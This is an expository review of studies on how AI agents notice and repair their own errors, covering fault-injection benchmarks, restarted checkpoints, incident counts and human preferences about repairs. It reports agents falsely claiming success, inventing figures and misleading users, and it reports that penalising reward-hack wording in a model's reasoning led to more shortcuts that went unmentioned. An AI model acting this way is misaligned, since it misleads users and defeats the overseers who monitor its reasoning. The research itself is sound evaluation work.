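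Kaynar and colleagues call all the wrong answers "fabrications". The word fits an agent that invents a number, but the agent that received half a sales file correctly added up the rows it had. Their monitor mainly checks whether the figures in an answer appear in or follow from the tool results. It cut wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial results, because a total calculated from incomplete data still passes the check.

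Agents also tell users that a task is done when it isn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that false claims of success accompanied 3% to 48% of failures in simulated customer service, depending on the setting. The best language model scored 0.65 at detecting these claims, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

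### Counting only tasks the agent can do

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach to agents that can't do a task even without a fault. It ran each task twice with the same random seed, once with a fault and once without, and counted recovery only where the fault-free run had succeeded.

The main experiment used a fault called a lost acknowledgment. For example, an agent asks a payment service to charge $1,200 for a subscription. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice. To succeed, the agent must finish the task without any action taking effect twice.

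Two small Llama models produced 2,880 pairs of runs on 12 tasks. The fault-free run succeeded in 2,406 pairs (83.5%). In 1,124 of those, the agent also succeeded with the fault, so

conditional recovery rate = 1,124 ÷ 2,406 = 46.7%

Dividing by all 2,880 pairs instead would give a lower figure, 39.0%, but would count 474 pairs as failed recoveries even though the agent had failed without any fault.

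A model gets a recovery score only on the tasks it can do, and for a weak model these are probably the easier ones. A fair comparison should therefore use tasks that both models can do. On ten such tasks, the smaller Llama model recovered in 54% of cases and the larger one in 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A single fault-free success doesn't show that an agent can complete a task reliably. An agent that completes a task 60% of the time may succeed in the fault-free run and fail in the run with a fault, even if the fault is harmless. Using the same random seed for both runs should reduce this problem, but commercial services don't guarantee the same output each time. A second fault-free run, like Kraishan's, would show how much of the drop in success is ordinary variation.

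The results for individual tasks also raise doubts about what the 46.7% measures. When agents just retried failed calls, they recovered every time on three tasks and never on five. Three tasks had results in between, and no agent could do the twelfth even without a fault. This split came mainly from how each service handled a repeated request. A second attempt to create a software release tag does nothing because the tag already exists, but a second attempt to page an on-call engineer pages them again. The average therefore depends heavily on how many of the chosen services can safely receive the same request twice.

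Sah and colleagues tested this by changing the services. Only three of the 12 tasks originally used services that supported idempotency keys, which are labels that let a service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. When the researchers added support to the other services, recovery with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, rose from 33% to 97%. The models were the same, so nearly all of the improvement came from the services.

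When the failure happened mattered almost as much. When the two commercial models simply retried, they recovered in 78% of cases if the connection failed before the service had acted, but only 21% if it failed afterwards. Retrying is safe if the service hasn't acted but risky if it has, and the agent may not be able to tell which from the error alone. Checking whether the action has taken effect helps, where the service allows it.

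A recovery rate from such a test therefore describes an agent together with its tools. A developer could raise the rate by choosing better tools, which would make users safer but not make the agent better at handling faults elsewhere.

### Undetected failures in public incidents

Unnoticed faults also cause harm outside the laboratory. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents and found that in 152 (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In one, a coding agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 apps went online with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users.

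The 22% is not the share of agent errors that go undetected. The 695 incidents were publicly reported and came from two databases, and Wang and colleagues kept only cases in which a deployed system had caused a failure or harm involving the people who used or encountered it. An error that someone caught and fixed in time would rarely make the news, so the databases lack most of the successful detections needed to calculate a detection rate. The researchers also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 met their criteria, which suggests that they missed about 230 relevant incidents in the databases.

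Many of the incidents don't involve agents in this report's sense. Wang and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants, and in 453 of the 695 incidents a person took part in each step. Those 453 incidents account for 114 of the 152 undetected failures. In one, the consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government A$440,000 for a report that contained invented academic references. An academic outside the firm found them after publication.

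The taxonomy has separate categories for what goes wrong after someone notices a problem. In 60 incidents the problem was visible but there was no time to stop it, in 42 an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a person failed, and in 42 nobody could repair the damage. An incident can belong to several categories, so these counts can't be added up or used to calculate the chance of failure at each stage. Neither database has a field for whether the outcome could be undone.

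## Agents resumed from the same error

Injected faults come from an agent's tools. To study how agents recover from their own mistakes, a tester has to wait for them to make some. Different agents make different mistakes, so their recoveries are hard to compare, just as hospitals are hard to compare when they treat different patients. In *SecondChance*, Dokme and colleagues avoided this problem by restarting different agents from the same error.

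### How the errors were collected

Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, made 4,568 attempts at 487 tasks in three simulated environments. In τ²-bench, the agent serves customers of a phone company or a bank, and another language model plays the customer. In BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a script supplies the user's requests. In AppWorld, the agent uses a set of personal apps with no user present.

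A program compared the records after each action with the task's reference solution and flagged 1,886 suspicious changes. It checked successful attempts as well as failed ones, because an agent can pass a task's final test despite an earlier error. Dokme and colleagues then chose among these changes using a fixed rule that balanced error types and model sizes and ignored how any agent later recovered. This produced 129 checkpoints, which are states saved just after an error. Of these, 38 came from τ²-bench, 37 from BFCL and 54 from AppWorld. Only 27 of the 129 were reviewed individually, and a departure from the reference can be a valid alternative, so a few of the others may not be errors.

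In a typical case, a customer wants roaming on one phone line and the agent enables it on another. The system reports success, so nothing alerts the agent to the mistake. Many of the 129 cases are service errors like this one, not safety violations. Only one is classed as an action the service's policy forbids. Some of the others, such as a duplicate payment, do cost the user money, but an agent that repairs such mistakes well won't necessarily respond well after leaking someone's password.

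Each agent resumed from each checkpoint at four levels of help:

| Level | What the agent learns about the error |
|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing |
| Notified | An earlier action was a mistake |
| Localized | Which action it was |
| Plan-assisted | What the action changed, how to undo it if a way is known, and when to involve the user |

The ten open-weight models ran on all 129 checkpoints. Two OpenAI-hosted models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, ran on the 75 checkpoints from τ²-bench and BFCL. Each model ran once per checkpoint at each level, for a total of 5,760 continuations.

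### The same cases for every agent

Hospital researchers can only approximate this design. *Assessing Hospital Surgical Quality* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) matched each surgical patient at a hospital to 10 Medicare patients from across the United States on 200 characteristics, such as the operation, other illnesses and neighborhood poverty. At a large teaching hospital in Pennsylvania, 3.8% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 5.2% of their matches. At a regional hospital, 5.3% died, compared with 4.3% of their matches.

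The two hospitals are still held to different standards, because each is compared with patients like its own. The teaching hospital did mostly general surgery, while nearly half of the regional hospital's patients had orthopedic operations. The results don't show how either hospital would do with the other's patients. *Developing a template matching algorithm for benchmarking hospital performance* uses a different method for US veterans' hospitals. Researchers draw up one template of 300 hospitalizations and select the patients at each hospital who match it best.

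Resuming every agent from the same 129 checkpoints controls for more than matching patients across hospitals does. Matching can't balance an illness that nobody recorded, but a restored checkpoint reproduces everything in the simulation, including features that nobody measured. It also removes recording bias, since the evaluators settle the list of errors before any agent resumes. Small differences remain. The simulated customer may answer two agents differently, and in 49 runs the software rejected the saved history or the model returned no message. Those runs count as failed recoveries.

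The advantage is lost when models face different checkpoints, as they do in the study's main table. The table pools each model's results over every environment it ran in, which gives 75 checkpoints for the OpenAI models and 128 or 129 for the others. With a repair plan, GPT-5.4-mini corrected 19% of its errors and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b corrected 12%. On the 75 checkpoints they share, GPT-5.4-mini corrected 14 errors and gpt-oss-120b corrected 13, and each completed four recoveries. Most of the apparent difference comes from AppWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini never ran.

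### Whether a fix exists

An agent may fail to recover because recovery was impossible. Dokme and colleagues therefore looked for a way to fix each error before testing the 12 models. A fix is "demonstrated" if a sequence of permitted actions, carried out on the restored checkpoint, undoes the error. It is "proven impossible" if the environment's code shows that no available operation can undo the error. Otherwise it is "unknown."

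| | Demonstrated | Proven impossible | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 18 | 4 | 16 |
| BFCL | 19 | 11 | 7 |
| AppWorld | 20 | 0 | 34 |
| Total | 57 | 15 | 57 |

The indicator that Schwappach and colleagues used for Swiss hospitals draws a similar line by counting only treatable complications. But "treatable" describes a type of complication. Although doctors can treat sepsis, a particular patient with it may be past saving, and nobody can rerun the case to find out. The checkpoint label applies to one specific error, and a fix counts as demonstrated only if somebody has carried it out.

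The results fit the labels. No run corrected an error whose fix was impossible, and the models corrected only four of the 57 errors in the unknown group. However, 12 of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix went uncorrected in every run.

But "impossible" is a strict label. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it ordered one share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading service can cancel an order but can't delete it, and the error counts as corrected only if the order book looks as if the order had never been placed. Many customers would probably accept a cancelled order as a repair, so some of the 15 errors might count as fixable if the criterion were what the user would accept.

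The label also affects the best model's recovery rate. With a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol completed 13 recoveries in τ²-bench, which is 34% of all 38 checkpoints but 72% of the 18 with a demonstrated fix. The 72% better measures the model's skill, while the 34% is closer to what users would experience if the model faced this mix of errors.

### Why a notice alone rarely helps

GPT-6.1-sol had the best pooled results. It completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% with a repair plan. Most models did far worse. The table combines the runs of all the models. In each pair, the first number is how many runs corrected the error, and the second is how many recovered completely.

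| | Unaided | Notified | Localized | Plan-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (455 runs per level) | 9, 8 | 11, 9 | 14, 11 | 54, 17 |
| BFCL (444) | 11, 7 | 11, 7 | 11, 5 | 72, 37 |
| AppWorld (538) | 8, 7 | 11, 11 | 8, 8 | 25, 18 |

In the formula R = D × C, a notice should bring D, the chance of noticing the error, close to 1. Yet notices raised the number of corrections only from 28 to 33 out of 1,437 runs, while repair plans raised it to 151. For most of these models, a better monitor would therefore achieve little unless it also provided repair instructions.

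On 18 of the BFCL checkpoints, the ten open-weight models received the exact commands that would undo the error, but they corrected it in only 74 of 180 runs. In another test, the testing software repaired the error before the agents resumed, and they finished the task in 83 of 180 runs, compared with 64 of 180 when the same models started from scratch. Much of the shortfall in complete recovery therefore comes from models that struggle with the task itself.

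GPT-6.1-sol, by contrast, benefited from every level of help. In τ²-bench it corrected 9 errors unaided, 11 after a notice, 14 with the location and 16 with a plan. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among strong models that operate a computer through its screen. They resumed each of six agents from its own errors in long tasks, often across several applications. The three strongest, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, together recovered from 18% of their errors unaided, 24% when told that an error existed and 37% when told its location and type.

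Knowing where the error began matters in such tasks because the original mistake is often no longer on the screen. In one task, an agent auditing a user's subscriptions skips the real payment records and invents charges. The invented figures go into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into a draft post, so correcting only the post would leave the memo wrong. When the error began in a different application, unaided agents went back to that application in only 33% of runs, compared with 93% when they knew the location. But at every level of help, only about one in ten of the runs in which agents went back ended in recovery. That figure includes all six agents, three of which could rarely complete such tasks even from a clean start.

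### Corrected errors and complete recoveries

Besides meeting the requirements described earlier, a complete recovery must leave protected records intact and, in τ²-bench, meet the customer's goal without any false claims. The table shows results with a repair plan for five of the models, giving the number of errors corrected and then the number of complete recoveries.

| | τ²-bench | BFCL | AppWorld |
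|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 16, 13 | 16, 7 | not run |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2, 1 | 11, 9 | 7, 6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3, 2 | 7, 5 | 5, 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6, 1 | 8, 3 | not run |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 3 |

Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the 38 errors in τ²-bench but completed no recoveries, because it never met the customer's original goal. In BFCL, GPT-6.1-sol corrected more errors than Gemma-4-31B but completed two fewer recoveries. That gap is small, but Gemma was also ahead when Dokme and colleagues ran the fixable BFCL checkpoints three times each (28 of 57 runs, against 21 for GPT-6.1-sol).

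For safety, correcting the error is arguably more important than completing the request. A customer who no longer pays for unwanted roaming but still has an open request is probably better off than one whose request is complete but who still pays for the roaming. Evaluators should therefore publish a model's correction rate even if the model completes few recoveries.

Task success is a poor substitute for either measure. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the error in place. In τ²-bench, GPT-6.1-sol and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed the task's test in similar numbers of unaided runs (18 and 17), but GPT-6.1-sol corrected nine errors in its 38 runs and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B corrected none.

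Without a plan, most models also rarely told the customer about their errors. On the 18 τ²-bench checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer in 74% of these runs. No other model did so in more than 6%, even though in some of the runs the model was told that an error existed or where it was. With a plan, six models told the customer in more than 60% of runs. However, the plan includes a reminder of when to involve the user, so those figures partly measure how well models follow instructions. One of the six, gpt-oss-20b, told the customer in 61% of runs but corrected nothing. An AI judge decided whether the agent had told the customer, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones.

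A recovery counts as complete even if the agent corrects the error first and tells the customer afterwards. A stricter rule would require the customer's agreement before the correction. In the repeated runs on τ²-bench, GPT-6.1-sol completed 32 of 54 recoveries (59%) when it was given only the location of the error, but just two (4%) would count under the stricter rule. When it was given a plan with an instruction to ask first, the stricter rule would lower the count only from 44 to 43.

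Agents with a plan corrected the error at some point in 168 runs but later undid the correction in 18 of them, including 13 of 84 in BFCL. When the testing software had already made the repair, agents undid it in 20 of 180 runs. A score taken at the moment of correction would count all of these runs as successes, so evaluators need to check the records again when the run ends.

### How the selection of errors affects the rate

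Recovery rates from different studies aren't comparable unless the researchers selected errors in the same way. Three studies of natural errors differ enormously:

| Study | Errors included | Recovered without help |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Every error found in ordinary runs | 52% |
| Hu and colleagues | Errors behind a failed task that the agent had not undone | 4.5% |
| Dokme and colleagues | Wrong changes to records that still needed repair | 1.5% |

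The studies also used different models and definitions of recovery, but selection probably explains much of the gap. Duan and colleagues include slips such as typing a departure city into the browser's address bar, which an agent can see on its next screen. Half of the recoveries in their data took at most two or three steps. The errors in *SecondChance* usually come with a message that the action succeeded.

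Hu and colleagues started from failed tasks and looked for the earliest mistake that the agent had not undone, which excludes every error the agent repaired during its original run. The 4.5% therefore measures how agents do on a second attempt at errors they had already failed to undo, and it is weak evidence of how often they recover in ordinary use.

This kind of selection also makes it hard to compare strong agents. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the original tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 69%. When resumed from their own errors, GPT 5.5 recovered from 21.7% of states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. Hu and colleagues note that GPT 5.5's remaining errors were harder, so the small difference doesn't show that Claude is better at recovery. Determining whether it is would require testing both agents on the same errors.

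### Own errors and inherited errors

When every agent gets the same error, most of them continue from another model's mistake. *SecondChance* presents the history as the agent's own. In AppWorld, for example, the help text that locates the error refers to "the code you ran at step 5." Even so, an agent may be better or worse at spotting errors in work unlike its own.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on math problems. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then inserted a mistake, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued from the altered text. In a second version, all the models continued from openings that one other model had written, with mistakes inserted in the same way. The table shows how often they reached the right answer on GSM8K, a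 set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | Own opening | Another model's opening |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Command R7B | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 9.3% | 9.2% |

For six of the seven models, the source of the opening made a difference of less than five points, but QwQ dropped from second place to fourth. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on a style of writing that the other model's openings lacked. QwQ's gap was smaller on harder competition problems, at 61.6% against 50.8%.

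The models never made the inserted mistakes themselves, even when they had written the rest of the opening. The study therefore shows the effect of unfamiliar writing, but not whether models are worse at noticing the kinds of mistake they tend to make. A model that misunderstands a refund policy may well misunderstand it again when checking its work, while a different model would catch the error. If so, tests with inherited errors would overstate how well models recover from their own errors.

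How the history is labeled can also affect whether a model corrects an error. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put the same false claim either in a model's own thoughts or in a message from another source, then asked the model to check its reasoning. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim 17% of the time when it appeared only as the model's own thought and 70% of the time when it also appeared as an entry in the system's memory. Repeating the claim within the model's thoughts helped little, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference.

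Chen and colleagues chose problems where the model had already failed to correct the claim, which may exaggerate the difference. The label also had little effect on final answers, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake, but it could still affect whether a model tells a user what went wrong. *SecondChance* labels the inherited history as the agent's own, so its agents probably still have most of this handicap. A test that asked agents to clean up after a colleague might overstate how well they notice their own errors.

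These studies suggest that results on shared errors give a reasonable first ranking of models, with occasional large mistakes like the one for QwQ. But the evidence comes mostly from math, and none of the studies tested the same agents on matched sets of their own and inherited errors in tasks with tools.

### How long repair remains possible

Whether an agent recovers may also depend on how soon it acts. A bank might be able to cancel a pending payment but not recall it a day later. Dokme and colleagues looked for points after which recovery was no longer possible in 30 of the BFCL runs that supplied their errors. To locate such a point exactly, they had to demonstrate a fix just before an action and prove that no fix existed just after it.

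They found the exact point where the window closed in nine runs, and in all nine the error itself closed it. In 14 other runs a fix was still available at the end, and in seven they couldn't tell. So in every run they could classify, the error was either irreversible at once or fixable until the end. The seven unclear runs could include windows that closed some time after the error, and a simulated service may have fewer deadlines than a real bank. The strict definition of a fix also makes some errors look more final than they are, as with the order for one share.

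In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied timing in 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. Annotators marked three points in each run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the run never got back on track, and the first visible sign of trouble. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the median run lasted 27 steps. The median gap between that error and the point of no return was one step. There was no gap in 39% of runs, but in 239 runs it was more than ten steps.

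The first visible sign came at a median of step 16, about ten steps after the median error. This lag is a difference between two medians, so it may not match the typical gap. For example, the median point of no return was around step 12, five steps after the median error, but the typical gap between the two was only one step.

The "point of no return" here means only that no recovery followed. In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2, but the command silently failed, and the agent then built a website in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues place the point of no return at step 6. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. The agent could presumably still have moved the files. Restarting other agents from states like this one would show how many of these failures were still repairable.

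Hu and colleagues similarly resumed agents at different delays after an error. Agents recovered from 7.8% of states immediately after the error, 2.0% after 20 steps and none after 25. They could see only their last 20 screenshots, and Hu and colleagues attribute much of the final drop to agents no longer seeing the original mistake. But that drop was from five recoveries in 247 states to none in 180, which is too few to say much about the cause. The fall over the first 20 steps is clearer, although states with long delays could come only from runs that continued long enough after the error.

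Automatic monitors may struggle to warn in time. Zhao and colleagues asked a language model to read the beginnings of runs and judge whether each had passed the point of no return. Its warnings were correct 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of the runs that had passed that point, and it flagged no more than 9% of failures beforehand. A late warning could still help with errors like the 14 in BFCL that remained fixable to the end, but only a check before the agent acted would have helped with the nine that were irreversible at once.

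## Agents repairing harm on a computer

Software can check the records to see whether an agent has refunded a duplicate payment. Other kinds of harm can be repaired in several ways, and people may disagree about which is best. Li and colleagues studied such cases with agents that operate a desktop computer.

In their example of a malicious software update, the infected computer is already taking part in a cyberattack. The agent could disconnect it from the network and kill the malicious process, which would stop the attack quickly but leave the update installed. It could roll back the update, delete anything the update added and run an antivirus scan. Restoring the whole system from a trusted backup would be more thorough, but the user would lose any work saved since the backup. The agent could also wipe the disk, reinstall the operating system, change every password and check whether the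 attackers had reached other computers, but that might keep the user from working for a day.

### Scoring the path to a safe state

Li and colleagues describe a computer as being in one of many possible states, each either harmful or safe. An action, such as a click or a typed command, moves it from one state to another. The agent starts in a harmful state and has to reach one of a set of safe states, S. The path, τ, is the sequence of actions and states along the way. A function Q scores how desirable people find a path, and the agent's goal is to

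maximize the average of Q(τ), provided that τ ends in S

(The original notation uses R for this score, but R already stands for the recovery rate.) Whether the path ends in S is a yes-or-no test, like the criterion used to calculate a recovery rate. Q then separates good repairs from poor ones.

A state counts as safe if the agent has repaired the harm as far as possible, so S can include states in which some harm remains. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, an agent testing a booking system removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore the member's place. The agent might still reach a safe state by this definition.

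In the experiments, the agent's instructions describe the harm that has occurred. This fits the assumption of a perfect detector, so the scores measure only C in the formula R = D × C.

Assuming a perfect detector also affects which repair looks best, because under that assumption the agent never repairs a healthy computer. Real detectors sometimes raise false alarms, and wiping a healthy computer's disk does far more damage than disconnecting the computer for a few minutes. An agent that might be wrong about the harm therefore has more reason to start with a mild repair.

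### What people want from a repair

To find out what makes a repair good, Li and colleagues had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent had caused harm, along with possible repair plans. Twenty people with programming skills each compared two pairs of plans and explained what they liked and disliked. The researchers grouped the recurring themes in these 40 responses into eight criteria.

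In the main study, 230 people made 1,130 judgments. They rated two plans from 1 to 5 on each criterion, then chose the one they would want if the harm had happened to them. A statistical model estimated how an extra point on each criterion changed the odds of choosing a plan when the other ratings stayed the same.

| Criterion | What a high rating means | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The agent can finish the repair quickly | +29% |
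| Focus | The plan targets the core problem without overreach | +28% |
| Side harms | The plan avoids creating new harm | +9% |
| Communication | The plan keeps affected people informed | +9% |
| Autonomy | The plan respects the user's choices | +6% |
| Likelihood of success | The plan will probably work | −2% |
| Long-term resolution | The plan prevents the harm from recurring | −8% |
| Comprehensiveness | The plan deals with every part of the harm | −27% |

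Only speed, focus and comprehensiveness had statistically significant effects, and those effects were modest. If two plans were otherwise equally attractive, an extra point for speed would raise a plan's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%.

Li and colleagues conclude that people prefer fast, targeted repairs, even if they are less thorough. However, the same model suggests that people don't care whether a plan will work, which is hard to believe. The ratings probably overlap. If people tend to rate focused plans as likely to succeed, it is hard to separate the effects of focus and likely success on their preferences. The result for comprehensiveness also compares plans with equal ratings for success and long-term resolution, so it doesn't show that people would accept a quick repair that left the malware running.

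Preferences also depended on the situation. Speed mattered most in scenarios about traffic routing, and autonomy in those about mental health support. Communication mattered most when the agent managed people's access to computer systems and least on social media. A score with fixed weights would not reflect these differences.

### What an agreement of 0.15 means

Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.15. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

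kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If people choose each of two plans about half the time, they will agree on about 65 of the 130 pairs by chance. A kappa of 0.15 means they agreed on about 75 (57.5%). With so few pairs, the true kappa could be from about 0 to 0.3.

This limits how well any single score for repair quality can match individual preferences. At this level of agreement, even a score that always favored the plan most people prefer would match a given person's choice at most about 69% of the time. It would reach that limit if 69% of people preferred the same plan in every pair. Two people would then agree in 0.69² + 0.31², or about 57%, of cases.

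Li and colleagues think the disagreement reflects real differences in values. The explanations from their first study partly support this. One person chose a plan because it would stop further damage immediately. Another, judging a case with millions of dollars at stake, rejected a plan because it stopped the harm but did nothing for those already affected.

But the study's design also encouraged disagreement, because the instructions for writing the scenarios required that no single way of fixing the harm be clearly best. People would probably agree more often about ordinary mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Careless answers would also lower agreement. Showing people the same pair twice would help distinguish carelessness from real disagreement, since someone with a firm preference should usually make the same choice again.

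### BackBench

Li and colleagues built BackBench, a test with 50 tasks on a simulated Ubuntu desktop. The tasks cover five kinds of harm: lost access to a system, financial loss, lost or corrupted data, deliberate misuse and security breaches. Each starting situation appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with 50, so there are only 25 distinct situations.

In one scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. To repair the harm well, the agent should delete the message, check who still has access to the file, share it in the right channel and tell the people affected about the mistake.

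The researchers tested three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The base version acted directly. In the other two, the model first wrote several repair plans, a second model chose one, and the agent received it as a guide.

One of the two planning versions had GPT-4.1 compare every pair of plans using the eight criteria, then picked the plan that won most often. The other scored each new plan with a reward model and picked the one with the highest score. The reward model was a small language model trained on the human judgments to score preferred plans higher than rejected ones. Such a model can learn that speed matters more in some situations than in others without a written rule.

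Thirty people then watched pairs of videos of the agents at work and chose the better repair. Li and colleagues converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a difference of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

They also had GPT-4.1 judge written summaries of the repairs.

| Comparison | Elo difference | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4.1 as judge |
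|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model v base | 120 | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Eight criteria v base | 75 | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Reward model v eight criteria | 45 | 56.5% | 40.2% |

A gain of 120 points means people preferred the reward model's repair about two times in three. Both planning versions clearly beat the base agent, but the reward model's 45-point lead over the other version is much less certain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this lead is within the margin of error, and GPT-4.1 preferred the other version. But GPT-4.1 had also chosen that version's plans, so it may have favored its own choices.

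### Why a win rate is not a recovery rate

Li and colleagues don't report how many repairs reached a safe state, and readers can't calculate this from the win rates. If judges always preferred a successful repair to a failed one and otherwise chose at random, a win rate of two thirds would mean that the two agents' success rates differed by 33 percentage points. The rates could be 5% and 38%, or 60% and 93%. If judges also considered the quality of the repair, the agents might have succeeded equally often.

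The judges' comments show that an agent could win with a poor repair. In one case, each agent sent a message asking people to disregard an earlier one, but neither explained what to do instead. The judge chose the agent that finished six seconds sooner. In another, the losing agent spent a long time trying to delete a false post, and the judge wasn't sure it had succeeded.

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, counted successful repairs. Their software checks for harm after an agent uses a tool. It follows written rules, each describing a kind of harm and how to repair it. Under one rule, an agent that copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder has to delete the copy and look for other exposed files.

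Agents using GPT-5 attempted 210 risky computer tasks, many involving phishing or fraud, and caused harm in 47. They detected 44 of these incidents (D = 94%) and repaired 43 of those 44 (C = 98%), so they recovered from 91% of the harmful incidents overall. The strongest agents tested by Hu and colleagues recovered from only 37% of their errors, even when they knew each error's location and type.

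The tasks differed, but the rules probably explain much of this gap. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to fit the test's own categories of harm, so the agents knew what to look for and what to do about it. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, the agents detected 39 of 44 incidents and repaired 33, a recovery rate of 75%. Some of the rules written by language models required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. Developers will face a similar problem with kinds of harm that nobody has anticipated.

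### Harm done by the repair

A yes-or-no count of repairs can leave out damage that the repairs cause. Suppose an agent makes 100 duplicate charges of $20 each. It refunds 80 of them, but in five of those cases it also cancels an unrelated order, costing the customer $500 each time. Its recovery rate is 80%, but customers lose $2,900 in total, compared with $2,000 if the agent had repaired nothing.

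Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often agents do harm while recovering from a failure. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, the simulated set of personal apps. An agent might write code that adds a product to a cart, creates an address and places an order. If the order fails, the first two steps have already taken effect. The agent sees an error, rewrites the code and runs it again, which may add the product to the cart a second time.

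The researchers sampled 200 cases in which code appeared to have failed partway through. They replayed the runs, and in 143 cases they confirmed that the failed code had changed something and could determine whether the agent then did harm. The agent did harm in 30 of those cases, and all 30 harms were still in place at the end of the run. After weighting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that the rate of harm is 24.6% (95% interval: 15.6% to 34.4%).

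| Kind of harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already taken effect | 20 |
| Made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product | 6 |
| Deleted the user's data, such as an existing shopping cart | 4 |

Some of the wrong new changes might have happened even without the failure. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, produced 77 of the 143 cases, and few came from 2026 models, so the rate may differ for current agents.

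Two language models independently labeled all 200 cases, and their labels for whether there had been harm matched in 169 of them (kappa = 0.63). Agreeing on whether a repair did harm seems easier than agreeing on which of two repairs is better, although two language models may also make the same mistakes.

People may not notice the risk of side harms when they read a plan. In the study by Li and colleagues, ratings for side harms had no clear effect on which plan people chose. The reward model was trained on those choices, without data on what happened when an agent carried out a plan. It may therefore favor a fast repair that does hidden damage.

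Preventing side harms is also difficult. In the study by Sah and colleagues, idempotency keys, the labels that let a service ignore a repeated request, prevented nearly all double actions. But a key works only if the agent reuses it when retrying. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, gpt-oss-20b supplied its own keys and often gave a repeated action a new one, and harm did not measurably fall. Keys that software generated from the content of each request would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases, but in 30 cases they would also have matched actions that the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied a cart may need to add the same product again.

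Another approach is to limit what an agent can do without permission. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a network-defense system that can take only reversible steps on its own, such as ending a login session. Irreversible steps, such as wiping data, need a person's approval. The system first tries each containment step on a simulated copy of the network, to catch mistakes such as cutting off the only server that translates website names into addresses. Under rules like these, an agent could disconnect a computer infected by a malicious update but would need approval to wipe its disk.

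## Training models to report and correct their errors

A developer who can measure how well a model notices and repairs its errors can also train the model on that measure. Reinforcement learning, the method Self-ReSET uses, makes behavior that raises the score more likely, whether or not that behavior makes the model safer.

### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example with code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

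The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google obtained them from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related words | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

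The last measure is a share of the shortcuts the model took, not of all its tasks. The 61% is a change in how often certain words appeared, not in how often the model took shortcuts. A developer who tracked only those words would have concluded that shortcuts had become much rarer, when the solutions suggested they had become more common.

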